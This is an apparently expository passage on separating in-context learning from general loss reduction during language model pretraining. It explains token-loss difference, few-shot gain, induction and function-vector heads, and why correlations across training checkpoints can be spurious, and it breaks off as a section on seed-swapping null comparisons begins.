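# Separating in-context learning from general loss reduction during pretraining

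## What do researchers measure when they measure in-context learning?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use the text already in its input. For example, a model predicts the tenth page of a novel better than the first because the earlier pages have introduced the characters. It may translate a French word correctly only when the prompt includes a few other translated words. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it uses this text. The ability arises during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model is trained on a very large body of text. Many researchers are trying to find out what inside the model produces it.

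A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The loss on one token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is one half, 2.30 when p is one tenth, and zero when p is 1. The pretraining loss is the average of this quantity over many tokens, so lower is better.

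Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training goes on. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) saved one every 100 steps of a 19,900-step run in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. A researcher can run any test on every checkpoint and plot the results as a curve.

During a training run, the loss falls and most measures of in-context learning rise. Two quantities that each move in one direction over the same period will correlate, often very strongly, even if nothing specific connects them. The same is true of any third quantity that grows during training, such as the strength of some component inside the model. So the correlation alone cannot show that a particular mechanism produces in-context learning, or even that in-context learning is anything more than a general improvement in prediction.

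### Two conceptions and their measures

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two rather different things, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The first, which they trace to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), is that context lowers the loss, so tokens late in a text are easier to predict than tokens near its start. The second, which they trace to the GPT-3 paper (Brown and colleagues, 2020), is that the model picks up a task, such as addition or translation, from a few worked examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose the first conception because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but they concede that it does not isolate any specific behaviour.

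Measurement under the Kaplan conception begins with the loss at position i:

L(i) = the average, over many texts, of −ln p(token i | tokens 1 to i − 1)

With only two texts, in which the model gives the right 50th token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, L(50) would be the mean of 0.69 and 2.30, or about 1.5 nats. Olsson and colleagues ran every checkpoint on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each and averaged position by position, which gives 512 numbers per checkpoint. They then boiled these down to one:

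token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

If the loss is 3.0 nats at position 50 and 2.6 at position 500, the difference is 0.4 nats, which is roughly what Olsson and colleagues found in their models after the phase change, a short early period of training in which this difference jumps. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking a geometric average (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49).

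Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. Position 500 is near the end of a 512-token text, and by position 50 the language and the type of document are usually clear. They call the measure the in-context learning score, and define it in one place as the loss at 500 minus the loss at 50 and in another as the reverse. Later papers also differ on the sign, which makes their results harder to compare. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses 500 minus 50, so a more negative score is better. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an early window of positions with a late one, and its score is positive when the late window has the lower loss. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reversed the sign so that higher is better.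 They also proposed the name token-loss difference, because the older name suggests that the score measures in-context learning in every sense.

The subtraction removes whatever the model gains from the first 49 tokens, and that gain can be large. Olsson and colleagues found that most of the advantage of large models over small ones appears within the first ten tokens of a text, and that the loss then falls by about the same amount in both.

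The Brown conception leads to few-shot accuracy, the share of test items that the model answers correctly after n worked examples:

A(n) = correct answers with n examples in the prompt ÷ number of test items

A model that names 60 of 100 capitals after seeing ten country-and-capital pairs has a ten-shot accuracy of 60%. Yin and Steinhardt used ten examples per prompt and 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025), which measures in-context learning in DNA models as well as language models, uses between 1 and 128 examples, draws new examples and a new query for each trial, and averages the results. It also reports a baseline, which is the score of a rule that always gives the most frequent answer among the examples. Accuracy no higher than this baseline gives little reason to think that the model has learnt anything about how inputs map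 to outputs.

Few-shot accuracy mixes what the examples contribute with what the model could do anyway. The natural remedy is to subtract:

few-shot gain = A(n) − A(0)

where A(0) is the accuracy on the same items without examples. If the model above names only 5 capitals when the prompt holds nothing but the country, its gain is 55 percentage points. The gain needs some care in reading, because a prompt that consists of the single word "Egypt" does not ask for a capital. A low A(0) may only show that the model had no way of telling what the task was. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, give figures that bear on this. On six simple tasks GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered 5.5% of queries correctly without examples, and 39.1% with examples whose answers the researchers had shuffled, so that inputs and outputs no longer matched.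 Presumably the shuffled examples still convey the format and the kind of word wanted. (Both figures cover only queries that GPT-J already answered correctly with ten proper examples, so subtracting them from 100% would overstate the gain.)

One more test strips away language altogether. The researcher draws a sequence of random tokens, repeats it without its last token, and checks whether the model predicts that token. After "cup seven green cup seven" the right answer is "green". In formula:

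accuracy on repeated random tokens = share of sequences r₁ … rₛ r₁ … rₛ₋₁ for which the model's top prediction is rₛ

Şahin and colleagues used 1,000 sequences with s = 25. Knowledge of grammar or geography doesn't help the model predict random tokens, because they follow no statistics it could have learnt in training. Only copying from earlier in the input helps.

### Extractive and abstractive tasks

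Few-shot tasks also fall into two classes, depending on whether the answer can be copied from the prompt. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues give the example of "foil car purple: foil" followed by "pen cloud window:", where the right continuation is "pen". In an abstractive task, the model must supply the answer from elsewhere. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" it should produce "Cairo".

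Some tasks classed as abstractive can be partly solved by copying, because they have few possible answers and the right one often appears among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran their tests a second time with examples chosen so that none had the same answer as the query. The average accuracy of an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters fell from 20.6% to 15.1% over 34 abstractive tasks, and from 39.2% to 4.7% on three tasks that use whole sentences. Copying may not explain the whole drop. If a task has only two possible answers, excluding the right one means that every example shows the answer that is wrong for the query, which will mislead a model that relies on the examples.

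The token-loss difference contains the same mixture. Şahin and colleagues classed a token as copyable if it had followed the same preceding token earlier in the context, and 31.7% of their training tokens were copyable. They propose a second version of the measure that uses only texts in which copying predicts neither the 50th token nor the 500th.

### How an induction head copies

The main candidate for a mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, a kind of attention head. Current language models are mostly transformers, which hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and update these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic job of an attention head as moving information from the vector at one position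 to the vector at another. The head computes a query at the current position and a key at every available position. The better a key matches the query, the more attention weight its position gets. The weights add up to one, and the head uses them to mix information from the available positions and add the result to the vector at the current position.

An induction head completes the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B]. Take a text in which "Doctor Okafor" occurs once and "Doctor" has just occurred again, and treat each word as one token:

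1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies to each position the identity of the token before it. The vector at "Okafor" now carries the information that "Doctor" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Doctor" forms a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "Doctor". The match is at "Okafor", so the attention goes there.
3. The head raises the logit of "Okafor", that is, the score that the model turns into a probability for the next token.

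The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. If there is no earlier match, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

A standard transformer needs two layers for this. A head computes its attention from the vectors at two positions, and in the first layer the vector at "Okafor" contains no information about the token before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information, because heads in the same layer can't use one another's output. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head fetches the position of the previous "Doctor" and the induction head attends to the position after it, but this also takes two heads in sequence. One-layer models use a cruder method. Elhage and colleagues found that heads in these models attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly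 come next, based on the statistics of the training text, and raise the probability of those tokens. The heads have no information about what came before those tokens in the context.

Literal induction does not even solve the extractive example above. The earlier colon preceded "foil", so the rule would predict "foil" again, but the answer is "pen". Olsson and colleagues go on to claim that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in large models, but this claim relies on a looser version of the rule. In that version, the head matches things similar to A and promotes things similar to B, as when it translates a sentence from English to French.

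To find induction heads, researchers compute an induction score for every head, also known as the prefix-matching score. Yin and Steinhardt feed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each token of the second copy they record how much of its attention the head places on the token that came next in the first copy:

induction score = the average, over the second copy, of the attention weight from token i to token i + 1 of the first copy

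They average over 1,000 such sequences and scale by the head's total attention, so the score runs from 0 to 1. A head that always puts 80% of its attention in the right place scores 0.8. Using random tokens also rules out heads that merely attend to plausible continuations.

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning that it raises the logit of the token it attends to, and they measure this with a separate score from −1 to 1. The two scores can diverge. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they describe a head that helps with translation and has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20.

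### Function vector heads

The rival candidate comes from Todd and colleagues. A function vector head is an attention head whose output carries a compact code of the task that the examples demonstrate, something like "give the capital". Researchers find such heads by intervention. They run the model on proper prompts for a task and record the head's average output. Then they run it on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer show what the task is, and put the recorded average in place of the head's actual output:

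function vector score = p(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − p(right answer | shuffled prompt)

If the probability of "Cairo" goes from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. The final score is an average over many prompts and tasks.

Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J and inserted the resulting vector into prompts without examples. Accuracy on the six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, again counting only queries that the model could answer with examples. So the vector seems to carry much of what the examples had supplied.

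The induction score measures a head's attention pattern on meaningless text, regardless of how the head affects the model's answers, whereas the function vector score measures how much the head's output helps the model answer few-shot questions. Comparing heads by few-shot accuracy therefore somewhat favors function vector heads. This is one reason to check which measure a study used, since few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference give different results when researchers remove heads.

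### Three claims about a training run

Suppose a checkpoint has a loss of 4.0 nats at position 50 and 3.8 at position 500, and a later checkpoint of the same run has losses of 3.4 and 3.2. The model improved in general, since it predicts better at both positions, but the token-loss difference is still 0.2 nats.

Suppose instead that the later checkpoint has losses of 3.4 and 2.9 at the two positions. The difference has grown to 0.5 nats, which supports a stronger claim: the model got better at using context, at least the context between those positions. Few-shot results support this claim less directly. If the model has learnt since the last checkpoint that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, it will do better on the capitals task with examples, even if it handles the examples as it did before. Its few-shot gain may rise too, because without examples it still cannot tell that the question is about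 capitals.

The strongest claim is that a specific mechanism caused the model to use context better, for instance that induction heads produced the extra 0.3 nats. This means that the gain would not have appeared if the heads had not formed, and no set of curves from a single ordinary run can show whether that is true. Switching the heads off in the finished model gives better evidence, but it only tests whether the model now depends on them. A model that could not form induction heads might have found another way to achieve the same gain.

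## Is in-context learning already counted in the loss?

If in-context learning means that context lowers the loss, then yes. The pretraining loss is an average over all positions, so for texts of T tokens

average loss = [L(1) + L(2) + … + L(T)] ÷ T

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from this formula in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, a theory of how the loss falls as the amount of training text grows. Let the gain from context at position i be L(1) − L(i), the amount by which the loss there is lower than on the first token. Then

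average loss = L(1) − average gain from context

Suppose that texts have only four tokens, with losses of 7, 4, 3 and 2 nats (invented numbers), which average 4. The gains from context, measured as the drop from the first token's loss, are 0, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3. The average loss equals the first token's loss minus the average gain (7 − 3 = 4). Because the pretraining loss already includes the gain from context, a strong correlation between the two would not be a new finding.

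The first token has no context, so the best a model can do there is to learn how often each token opens a text. It can presumably learn this early in training. From then on L(1) hardly moves, and every further fall in the average loss has to be a rise in the average gain. By this measure nearly everything that a model learns in pretraining counts as in-context learning, including the fact that "York" often follows "New", which takes one token of context and otherwise comes from the weights. That is too broad to be of much use. A later reference position removes most of it, and the identity holds for any reference position r:

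average loss = L(r) − average of [L(r) − L(i)] over all positions i

With r = 50, the token-loss difference is one of the terms in that average. The loss can fall because L(50) falls or because the gains relative to position 50 grow. Only measurement can show whether the two changes occur together.

A model can have a larger token-loss difference, meaning that its loss falls more from early to late tokens, and still have a higher average loss. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first is an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters. The second, a "grown" model, starts with four layers and reaches 36 by repeatedly copying some of them. The third, a "looped" model, runs one block of eight layers twice, so it has fewer parameters. The grown and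 looped models predict the earliest tokens worse than the ordinary one but gain more from context. The grown model catches up at around position 1,000 and ends with a lower average loss than the ordinary model. The looped model never catches up, so its average loss is higher despite its larger token-loss difference. Part of that larger difference may reflect its weaker start, since, as the paper notes, a change in the difference can come from either early or late tokens. Each model was also trained only once, so some of the gap could be chance.

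The loss of one-layer transformers falls during training, but Olsson and colleagues found that these models never develop much of a token-loss difference. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports a similar split in small GPT-2 models, where the scores of one-layer and two-layer models begin to diverge after 32 to 64 million training tokens.

### What the text allows and what the model misses

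Even an ideal predictor would have a loss above zero, because nobody can be certain how a text will go on. Let q be the true probability of the next token given everything before it, and p the model's probability. The loss then splits into two parts:

L(i) = H(i) + E(i)

H(i), the conditional entropy, is the average of −ln q at position i. E(i), the model's excess error, is the average of ln(q ÷ p). It is never negative, and is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) use this split in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* and call the two parts Bayes risk and approximation loss. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, H is 0.50 nats. A model that gives heads a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, so its excess error is 0.19 nats.

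Applied to the token-loss difference, the split gives

L(50) − L(500) = [H(50) − H(500)] + [E(50) − E(500)]

The entropy part is a property of the text, namely how much 450 more tokens of context would lower an ideal predictor's loss. The error part depends on the model. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability has the same loss everywhere, so its token-loss difference is zero. A perfect model has no excess error at either position, so its difference equals the entropy part.

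A model can score higher than a perfect model even if its loss is worse at both positions. Suppose H(50) is 2.5 nats and H(500) is 2.2 (all numbers here are invented). A perfect model would score 0.3. A model with an excess error of 0.5 at position 50 and 0.4 at position 500 would have losses of 3.0 and 2.6, and would score 0.4.

When researchers run all checkpoints on the same texts, the entropy part stays fixed, and any change in the token-loss difference must come from the model. Comparisons between kinds of text are harder to interpret because the entropy part can change too. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the loss of one open model, OLMo 2 1B, after contexts of different lengths. On web pages and Wikipedia articles the loss was still falling well beyond 1,000 characters, whereas on poems it seemed to level off. The same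 model would presumably have a smaller token-loss difference on poems, without being any worse at using context. Scheibner and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the leveling off is due to the poems themselves and how much to what the model saw in training.

Nobody knows H(i) for English, but a model's loss is never below it, so good models provide an upper bound. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on web text and found that the loss kept falling out to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four agreed almost perfectly. This might mean that all three are close to the true entropy, or that models of similar design, trained on similar data, fail to capture the same patterns. They also found that about half of the decline in OLMo 2's average uncertainty per token came from a growing group of tokens that it could predict almost with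 certainty. Copying names and phrases from earlier in the text would produce such a group, but Scheibner and colleagues did not test whether copying was the cause.

It is less clear whether excess error grows or shrinks along a text. Shi and colleagues argue that it grows, because a longer context is harder to model correctly. They trained small GPT-2-style models on 200 to 750 million tokens, with context windows of different lengths. Each amount of data had a best window length, beyond which the loss on new text rose, and this best length increased with the amount of data. If they are right, the token-loss difference starts below the text's entropy difference and approaches it as training proceeds. But Scheibner and colleagues found that their four models disagreed most in the first 100 characters, about 20 tokens, so some of them must have substantial excess error near the start too.

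Cagnetta and colleagues explain why more training data would help most with long contexts. The statistical link between two tokens gets weaker the further apart they are. A model that has seen P tokens can't distinguish a link from chance if the link is weaker than the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√P. More data therefore lengthens the context the model can use. If the link's strength falls with distance n as n^(−β), the usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). With β = 1 (an invented value), a hundred times more data would make it ten times longer.

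They trained separate models on different amounts of text, using Wikipedia articles and a collection of machine-written children's stories. As the amount of text increased, the losses after short contexts levelled off first. The theory correctly predicted how fast the average loss would fall with more data, especially for models with long context windows. This prediction assumes that a model quickly learns to use any context within its reach well. Scheibner and colleagues saw a similar order within a single training run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its losses after short contexts soon came close to their final values, while those after long contexts improved much more slowly.

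If this account is right, improving in general and getting better at using context are largely the same process later in training. A researcher who removes everything that correlates with the loss may also remove much of the in-context learning. The account is compatible with induction heads and almost any other mechanism, because it does not depend on how the model uses the longer context.

### Does next-token training imply in-context learning?

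Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) go further. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, they argue that any model which minimises its loss must learn from context, whatever its architecture. The argument is short:

1. The loss at each position is at least H(i). The average loss is therefore at its minimum only if L(i) = H(i) at every position.
2. Suppose that the statistics of the text are the same everywhere in it. Then H(i) can't rise along the text. Predicting token 500 from all 499 tokens before it is at least as easy as predicting it from the last 49, and that is exactly as hard as predicting token 50 from the 49 before it.
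3. So the losses of a model at the minimum stay level or fall along the text, and they fall wherever the additional context carries new information about the next token.

Real texts meet the condition in step 2 only roughly, since the opening of an article differs from its middle.

To test the argument, Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which they could calculate H(i) exactly. When the sequences were flips of a single biased coin, earlier flips did not help predict later ones, and the loss stayed level along the sequence. When the only rule was that two 1s are never adjacent, one token of context gave all the possible benefit. Another process always puts an even number of 1s between two 0s, and the loss fell exponentially towards its final level. In each case the transformer's losses converged on the calculated curve during training. A model that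 had learnt the process perfectly showed as much in-context learning as the data allowed, which was none for the single coin.

Another experiment is closer to what people usually mean by in-context learning. For each sequence, the researchers drew one coin from a bag of coins with different biases and flipped only that coin, so the model had to infer the bias from the flips. If the bag holds very many coins with evenly spread biases, the loss after n flips should be about 1/(2n) nats above its final level, which is 0.01 nats after 50 flips and 0.005 after 100. When the researchers gave a trained model a fair coin, the model's loss rose at first, because a few heads or tails in a row look like evidence of a biased coin. So how well a model learns about one coin in context depends on which other coins were in its training data.

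Riechers and colleagues also built a toy version of the case that induction heads handle well. Half of the sequences contain only "Mr. Wonka" and the other half only "Mr. Dursley", with filler words in between. After the first "Mr.", the two names are equally likely, so an ideal predictor has an expected loss of 0.69 nats. Once the name has appeared, it can predict the name with certainty for the rest of the sequence. A two-layer transformer learnt this, and its loss curves during training had a bump like the one Olsson and colleagues associate with the formation of induction heads.

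The researchers then trained a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward, on the same data. It has no attention heads, so it cannot form induction heads. It reached almost the same loss as the transformer at every position, and its training curves also showed signs of an abrupt transition. A sudden improvement in using context therefore does not require induction heads, at least on this task, though the task is very simple and a recurrent network might do worse on real text. Finding out what produced the gain within a transformer would require looking inside the model or intervening on it.

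For text that resembles the training data, the argument seems to explain why a gain from context exists at all. A model close to the minimum loss must have one, and needs no mechanism beyond whatever lets it predict well. But the argument applies at the minimum, and Riechers and colleagues leave earlier training to future work. A checkpoint with an average loss of 3.0 nats could have its excess error anywhere in the text. One-layer transformers illustrate the limitation, since even much longer training would presumably not give them the gain that a second layer makes possible.

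Low loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee high few-shot accuracy. A list of ten countries and their capitals, for example, is a rare kind of text, and a model could predict such lists badly while barely raising its average loss. If one training token in a million came from them, an extra loss of 5 nats on each of those tokens would raise the average by 0.000005 nats. Many few-shot prompts are also unlike anything in the training data. Riechers and colleagues restrict their claim to text from the training distribution, and say that a model's behavior outside it may well depend on its architecture.

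### A difference that stays near 0.4 nats

In Olsson and colleagues' models, the loss and the token-loss difference changed together only briefly. The difference rose from below 0.15 nats before the phase change to about 0.4 nats after it, then stayed there for the rest of training while the loss kept falling. In the large models, the phase change came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training, so for nearly the whole run L(50) and L(500) fell by about the same amount.

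The difference was also about the same in every model with more than one layer, from two-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. The large models get most of their lead before position 50. Olsson and colleagues suggest this may be because large models know more about the world and so have less to learn from the text. To check whether the constant difference came from the choice of positions, they also measured the drop in loss from various earlier positions to the last one, position 8,192. The models still differed only slightly, and for some starting positions the loss dropped more in the small models.

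This does not quite show that large models are no better than small ones at using context. Olsson and colleagues point out that the same drop may be harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, since the easy improvements have already gone. An invented example shows how much depends on the scale. Suppose that a checkpoint has losses of 3.6 nats at position 50 and 3.2 at position 500, and that a later one has 2.9 and 2.5:

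| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Token-loss difference | 0.4 nats | 0.4 nats |
| Difference as a share of the loss at position 50 | 11% | 14% |
| Typical probability of the correct token, position 50 → 500 | 2.7% → 4.1% | 5.5% → 8.2% |
| Share of the distance to an ideal loss of 2.0 nats | 25% | 44% |

The typical probability is a geometric average, and the ideal loss of 2.0 nats at position 500 is invented too. The gain in nats is unchanged, because context at the later checkpoint still multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by 1.5. But the gain in percentage points has doubled, and context now closes a much larger share of the gap to the ideal loss. Anyone who claims that in-context learning stopped improving after the phase change would have to explain why nats are the right unit.

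Other results suggest that this constancy does not always hold. The looped and grown models have larger token-loss differences than an ordinary model of the same depth. And if losses after long contexts keep improving once losses after short contexts have stopped, as Scheibner and colleagues found, the token-loss difference should increase slowly late in training. But they describe the effect as small, and Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each of their larger models, so both findings may be correct.

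### Why the difference correlates with its own parts

The difference between two measurements tends to correlate with each of them, and this has misled researchers in other fields. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, a paper on medical statistics, describes trials of drugs for lowering blood pressure in which pressure fell most in the patients who started with the highest readings. The researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for those patients, but the association disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

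The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let A and B be independent quantities with the same standard deviation s:

- The covariance of A − B with B is −s², because A contributes nothing to it.
- The standard deviation of A − B is √2 × s.
- The correlation is therefore −s² ÷ (√2 × s × s) = −1/√2, or about −0.71.

Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) demonstrate this with random numbers in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a paper on brain stimulation experiments. They drew 50 random values for performance before stimulation and 50 for after. The two sets were practically uncorrelated (−0.04), but the change correlated with the starting value at −0.67, which would be highly significant in a standard test.

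If L(50) and L(500) were unrelated noise of equal variance, the token-loss difference would likewise correlate at −0.71 with L(500), but at +0.71 with L(50). In-context learning would then appear to go with low or high loss, depending on the position chosen.

During training the two losses are anything but independent. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives a general formula for such cases. Written for the token-loss difference D, with ρ for the correlation between the two losses and s₅₀ and s₅₀₀ for their standard deviations across checkpoints, it is

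correlation of D with L(500) = (ρ × s₅₀ − s₅₀₀) ÷ √(s₅₀² + s₅₀₀² − 2ρ × s₅₀ × s₅₀₀)

Suppose ρ = 0.99, an invented but plausible value for two losses from the same run. The correlation is −0.83 if the loss at position 500 varies 20% more than the loss at position 50, and +0.74 if the loss at position 50 varies 20% more. A strong correlation of either sign may therefore mean only that one loss varied somewhat more than the other.

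The remedies from medicine help less here. One method Lega and colleagues recommend is to correlate the difference with the mean of the two measurements. This correlation is zero if both measurements vary equally, but it is −0.79 in the example where the loss at position 500 varies more. The average pretraining loss would presumably behave much like that mean, because it closely tracks the losses at both positions.

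Removing the trend from each curve can bring back the built-in correlation, because only the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next remains. If the fluctuations at the two positions are independent and of equal size, the correlation of the difference with L(500) is again −0.71. Few-shot gain has the same problem when compared with zero-shot accuracy, and so does the token-loss difference that excludes copyable tokens. A control variable that contains neither loss avoids this built-in correlation, although it may still share a trend with the difference.

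## How strongly do two unrelated quantities correlate over a training run?

Two unrelated quantities often correlate very strongly over a training run. A correlation of 0.9 is not unusual, and it will usually pass a standard significance test. Such a test estimates how often a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance if there were no link. Researchers usually accept a result if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%. But the calculation assumes that the data points are independent, and checkpoints aren't, because each one is the previous one plus a little more training.

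Statisticians have known about the problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation over the 46 years was 0.95. By the usual formula, the correlation between 46 pairs of unrelated values has a standard error of about 0.15 (1/√46). The observed value is more than six times that, and the odds against it are many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was plainly meaningless and concluded that the formula was badly wrong for data of this kind.

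To find out why, he drew numbered cards from a shuffled pack, built unrelated series from the draws, and correlated stretches of ten values with one another. He did this 600 times for each of three kinds of series:

| Kind of series | Correlations stronger than ±0.8 | Correlations stronger than ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Running totals of independent draws | 12% | 3% |
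| Running totals in which each step resembles the one before | 58% | 37% |

The shares in the first and last rows are approximate because he used the same draws in many pairs. A series of the last kind moves smoothly. If it has just risen, it will probably rise again, so a short stretch of it is close to a straight line up or down, and two such stretches correlate near +1 or −1. A loss curve measured on a large fixed set of texts resembles this kind more than the other two.

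Economists found the same problem in regressions. In *Spurious regressions in econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each with 50 values. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus new noise. A standard test at the 5% level found a significant relationship in about three quarters of the pairs. Granger and Newbold estimated that the test statistic would have to exceed 11.2, rather than the usual 2.0, for a relationship to count as significant.

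Adding more explanatory variables raised the false positive rate. When Granger and Newbold used five unrelated random walks to explain another, the test was significant 96% of the time, and the five walks accounted for 59% of the variation on average. So a researcher who fits the token-loss difference to the scores of five attention heads should expect a good fit even if none of the heads matters. The false positive rate fell to between 2% and 10% when Granger and Newbold used the step-to-step changes of the same walks instead of their levels.

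Collecting more data does not stop independent random walks from correlating. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, proved Yule's finding by deriving how widely the correlation between two such walks varies in the limit of infinitely many steps, and showed that the spread does not shrink to zero. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) proves that distance correlation, which also detects curved relationships, has the same problem. Its value on long independent walks settles at random somewhere between zero and one. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, does not help either, because two curves that never change direction have a rank correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

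### Trend, drift and common causes

The simplest source of such correlations is a shared time trend. Suppose that two quantities each equal the step number, from 1 to 15, plus independent noise with a variance of 4:

X(t) = t + noise, Y(t) = t + other noise

The step numbers 1 to 15 have a variance of (15² − 1)/12 = 18.67. This is also the covariance of X and Y, because the two noises have nothing in common. So

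correlation = 18.67 ÷ (18.67 + 4) ≈ 0.82

This is the value over many repetitions, and a single run may give a somewhat higher or lower one. If the run continues to step 150 with the same noise, the variance of the step numbers rises to 1,875 and the correlation rises to 0.998. Training for longer therefore makes the correlation stronger but not more informative.

Some of Yule's contemporaries attributed such correlations to "the common influence of the time-factor". Yule found this unsatisfying because time does not cause anything. He thought the marriage correlation was a fluke that would vanish if he could observe both quantities for much longer. The correlation between training curves, however, is reproducible. If a researcher retrains the model from another random seed (the number that determines its initial weights and usually the order of its training data), the loss will fall again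 and the induction score will presumably rise again. Getting the same correlation again is not evidence that either quantity affects the other.

Slow drift can also make two unrelated quantities correlate, even if they have no shared trend. There is little training between consecutive checkpoints, so a quantity that happens to be high at one will probably be high at the next. Measurements of two unrelated heads' attention patterns might both drift upwards in one run and in opposite directions in another. These correlations average to zero over many seeds but can be large in any single run.

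A real common cause is harder to deal with. Some seeds may start from initial weights that let the model learn everything sooner, so that induction heads form early and the token-loss difference also jumps early. The two quantities are then statistically dependent, and knowing when the heads formed in a given run helps predict when the difference will jump. But preventing the heads from forming might not change the jump at all.

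*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) defines two series as correlated only if their whole histories are statistically dependent over repetitions of the experiment. By this definition, X and Y above are uncorrelated despite the 0.82, because the trend is the same in every repetition and the noises are independent. Independent drifts are also uncorrelated, but a common cause that varies from run to run does count as a correlation. Repeated training runs can therefore expose trend and drift, but they can't distinguish a common cause from a mechanism.

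### What 150 checkpoints are worth

The effect of drift can be put in numbers. Suppose that a quantity fluctuates around a constant level, and that at each checkpoint it keeps a fraction a of its previous deviation from that level and adds new noise. Its lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, is then a. For two independent series of this type, with autocorrelations a and b, *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* gives a formula that goes back to the statistician M. S. Bartlett:

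effective sample size = n(1 − ab) ÷ (1 + ab)

With a = b = 0.95 and n = 150, the effective sample size is 150 × 0.0975 ÷ 1.9025 ≈ 7.7, so 150 checkpoints carry about as much information on the correlation as 8 independent observations would. With 8 observations, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. A researcher who enters 150 into the standard test will count any correlation above 0.16 as significant.

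Saving checkpoints more often barely changes this. Saving ten times as many over the same run would raise n to 1,500, but neighbouring checkpoints would be more alike, with an autocorrelation of about 0.995, so the effective sample size would still be 7.7. Only a longer run or more runs would increase it.

The approximation holds under fairly narrow conditions:

- The two series must be independent. *Statistical approaches to temporal and spatial autocorrelation in resting-state functional connectivity*, a paper on brain imaging in mice, points out that the approximation is accurate only when the true correlation is zero. It is therefore suitable for testing whether there is any link, but not for putting a margin of error around a real one.
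- Each series must fluctuate around a constant level, and the influence of past values must fade by the same factor at every step. More general formulas replace ab with a sum over longer lags.
- The run must be long compared with the memory of the series. At an autocorrelation of 0.95, about a third of a deviation is left after 20 checkpoints, so 150 checkpoints are enough. A version that allows for the finite length gives 8.2 instead of 7.7. With 15 checkpoints, the simple formula would give 0.8 of an observation, which makes no sense.

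Granger and Newbold use the same formula to show how strongly two short, unrelated series can correlate. If each series has 20 values and an autocorrelation of 0.9, their expected squared correlation is 0.47, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69.

If the conditions hold, a longer run eventually solves the problem. According to *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation of two AR(1)* (2023), the correlation between two independent series of this type follows a normal distribution around zero once they are long enough. This never happens with random walks, because nothing pulls them back to a constant level.

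A raw loss curve meets none of these conditions. It falls throughout the run, so its estimated autocorrelation will be close to 1 mainly because of the trend, and the resulting effective sample size means very little. At best, the formula applies to what remains after the trend is removed.

### Swapping seeds

A null comparison does not rely on such a formula. The researcher repeats the analysis on data in which the claimed link cannot exist and measures how strong the correlations are. Neuroscientists have tested several versions of this comparison because neural activity and animal behaviour both change slowly during an experiment.

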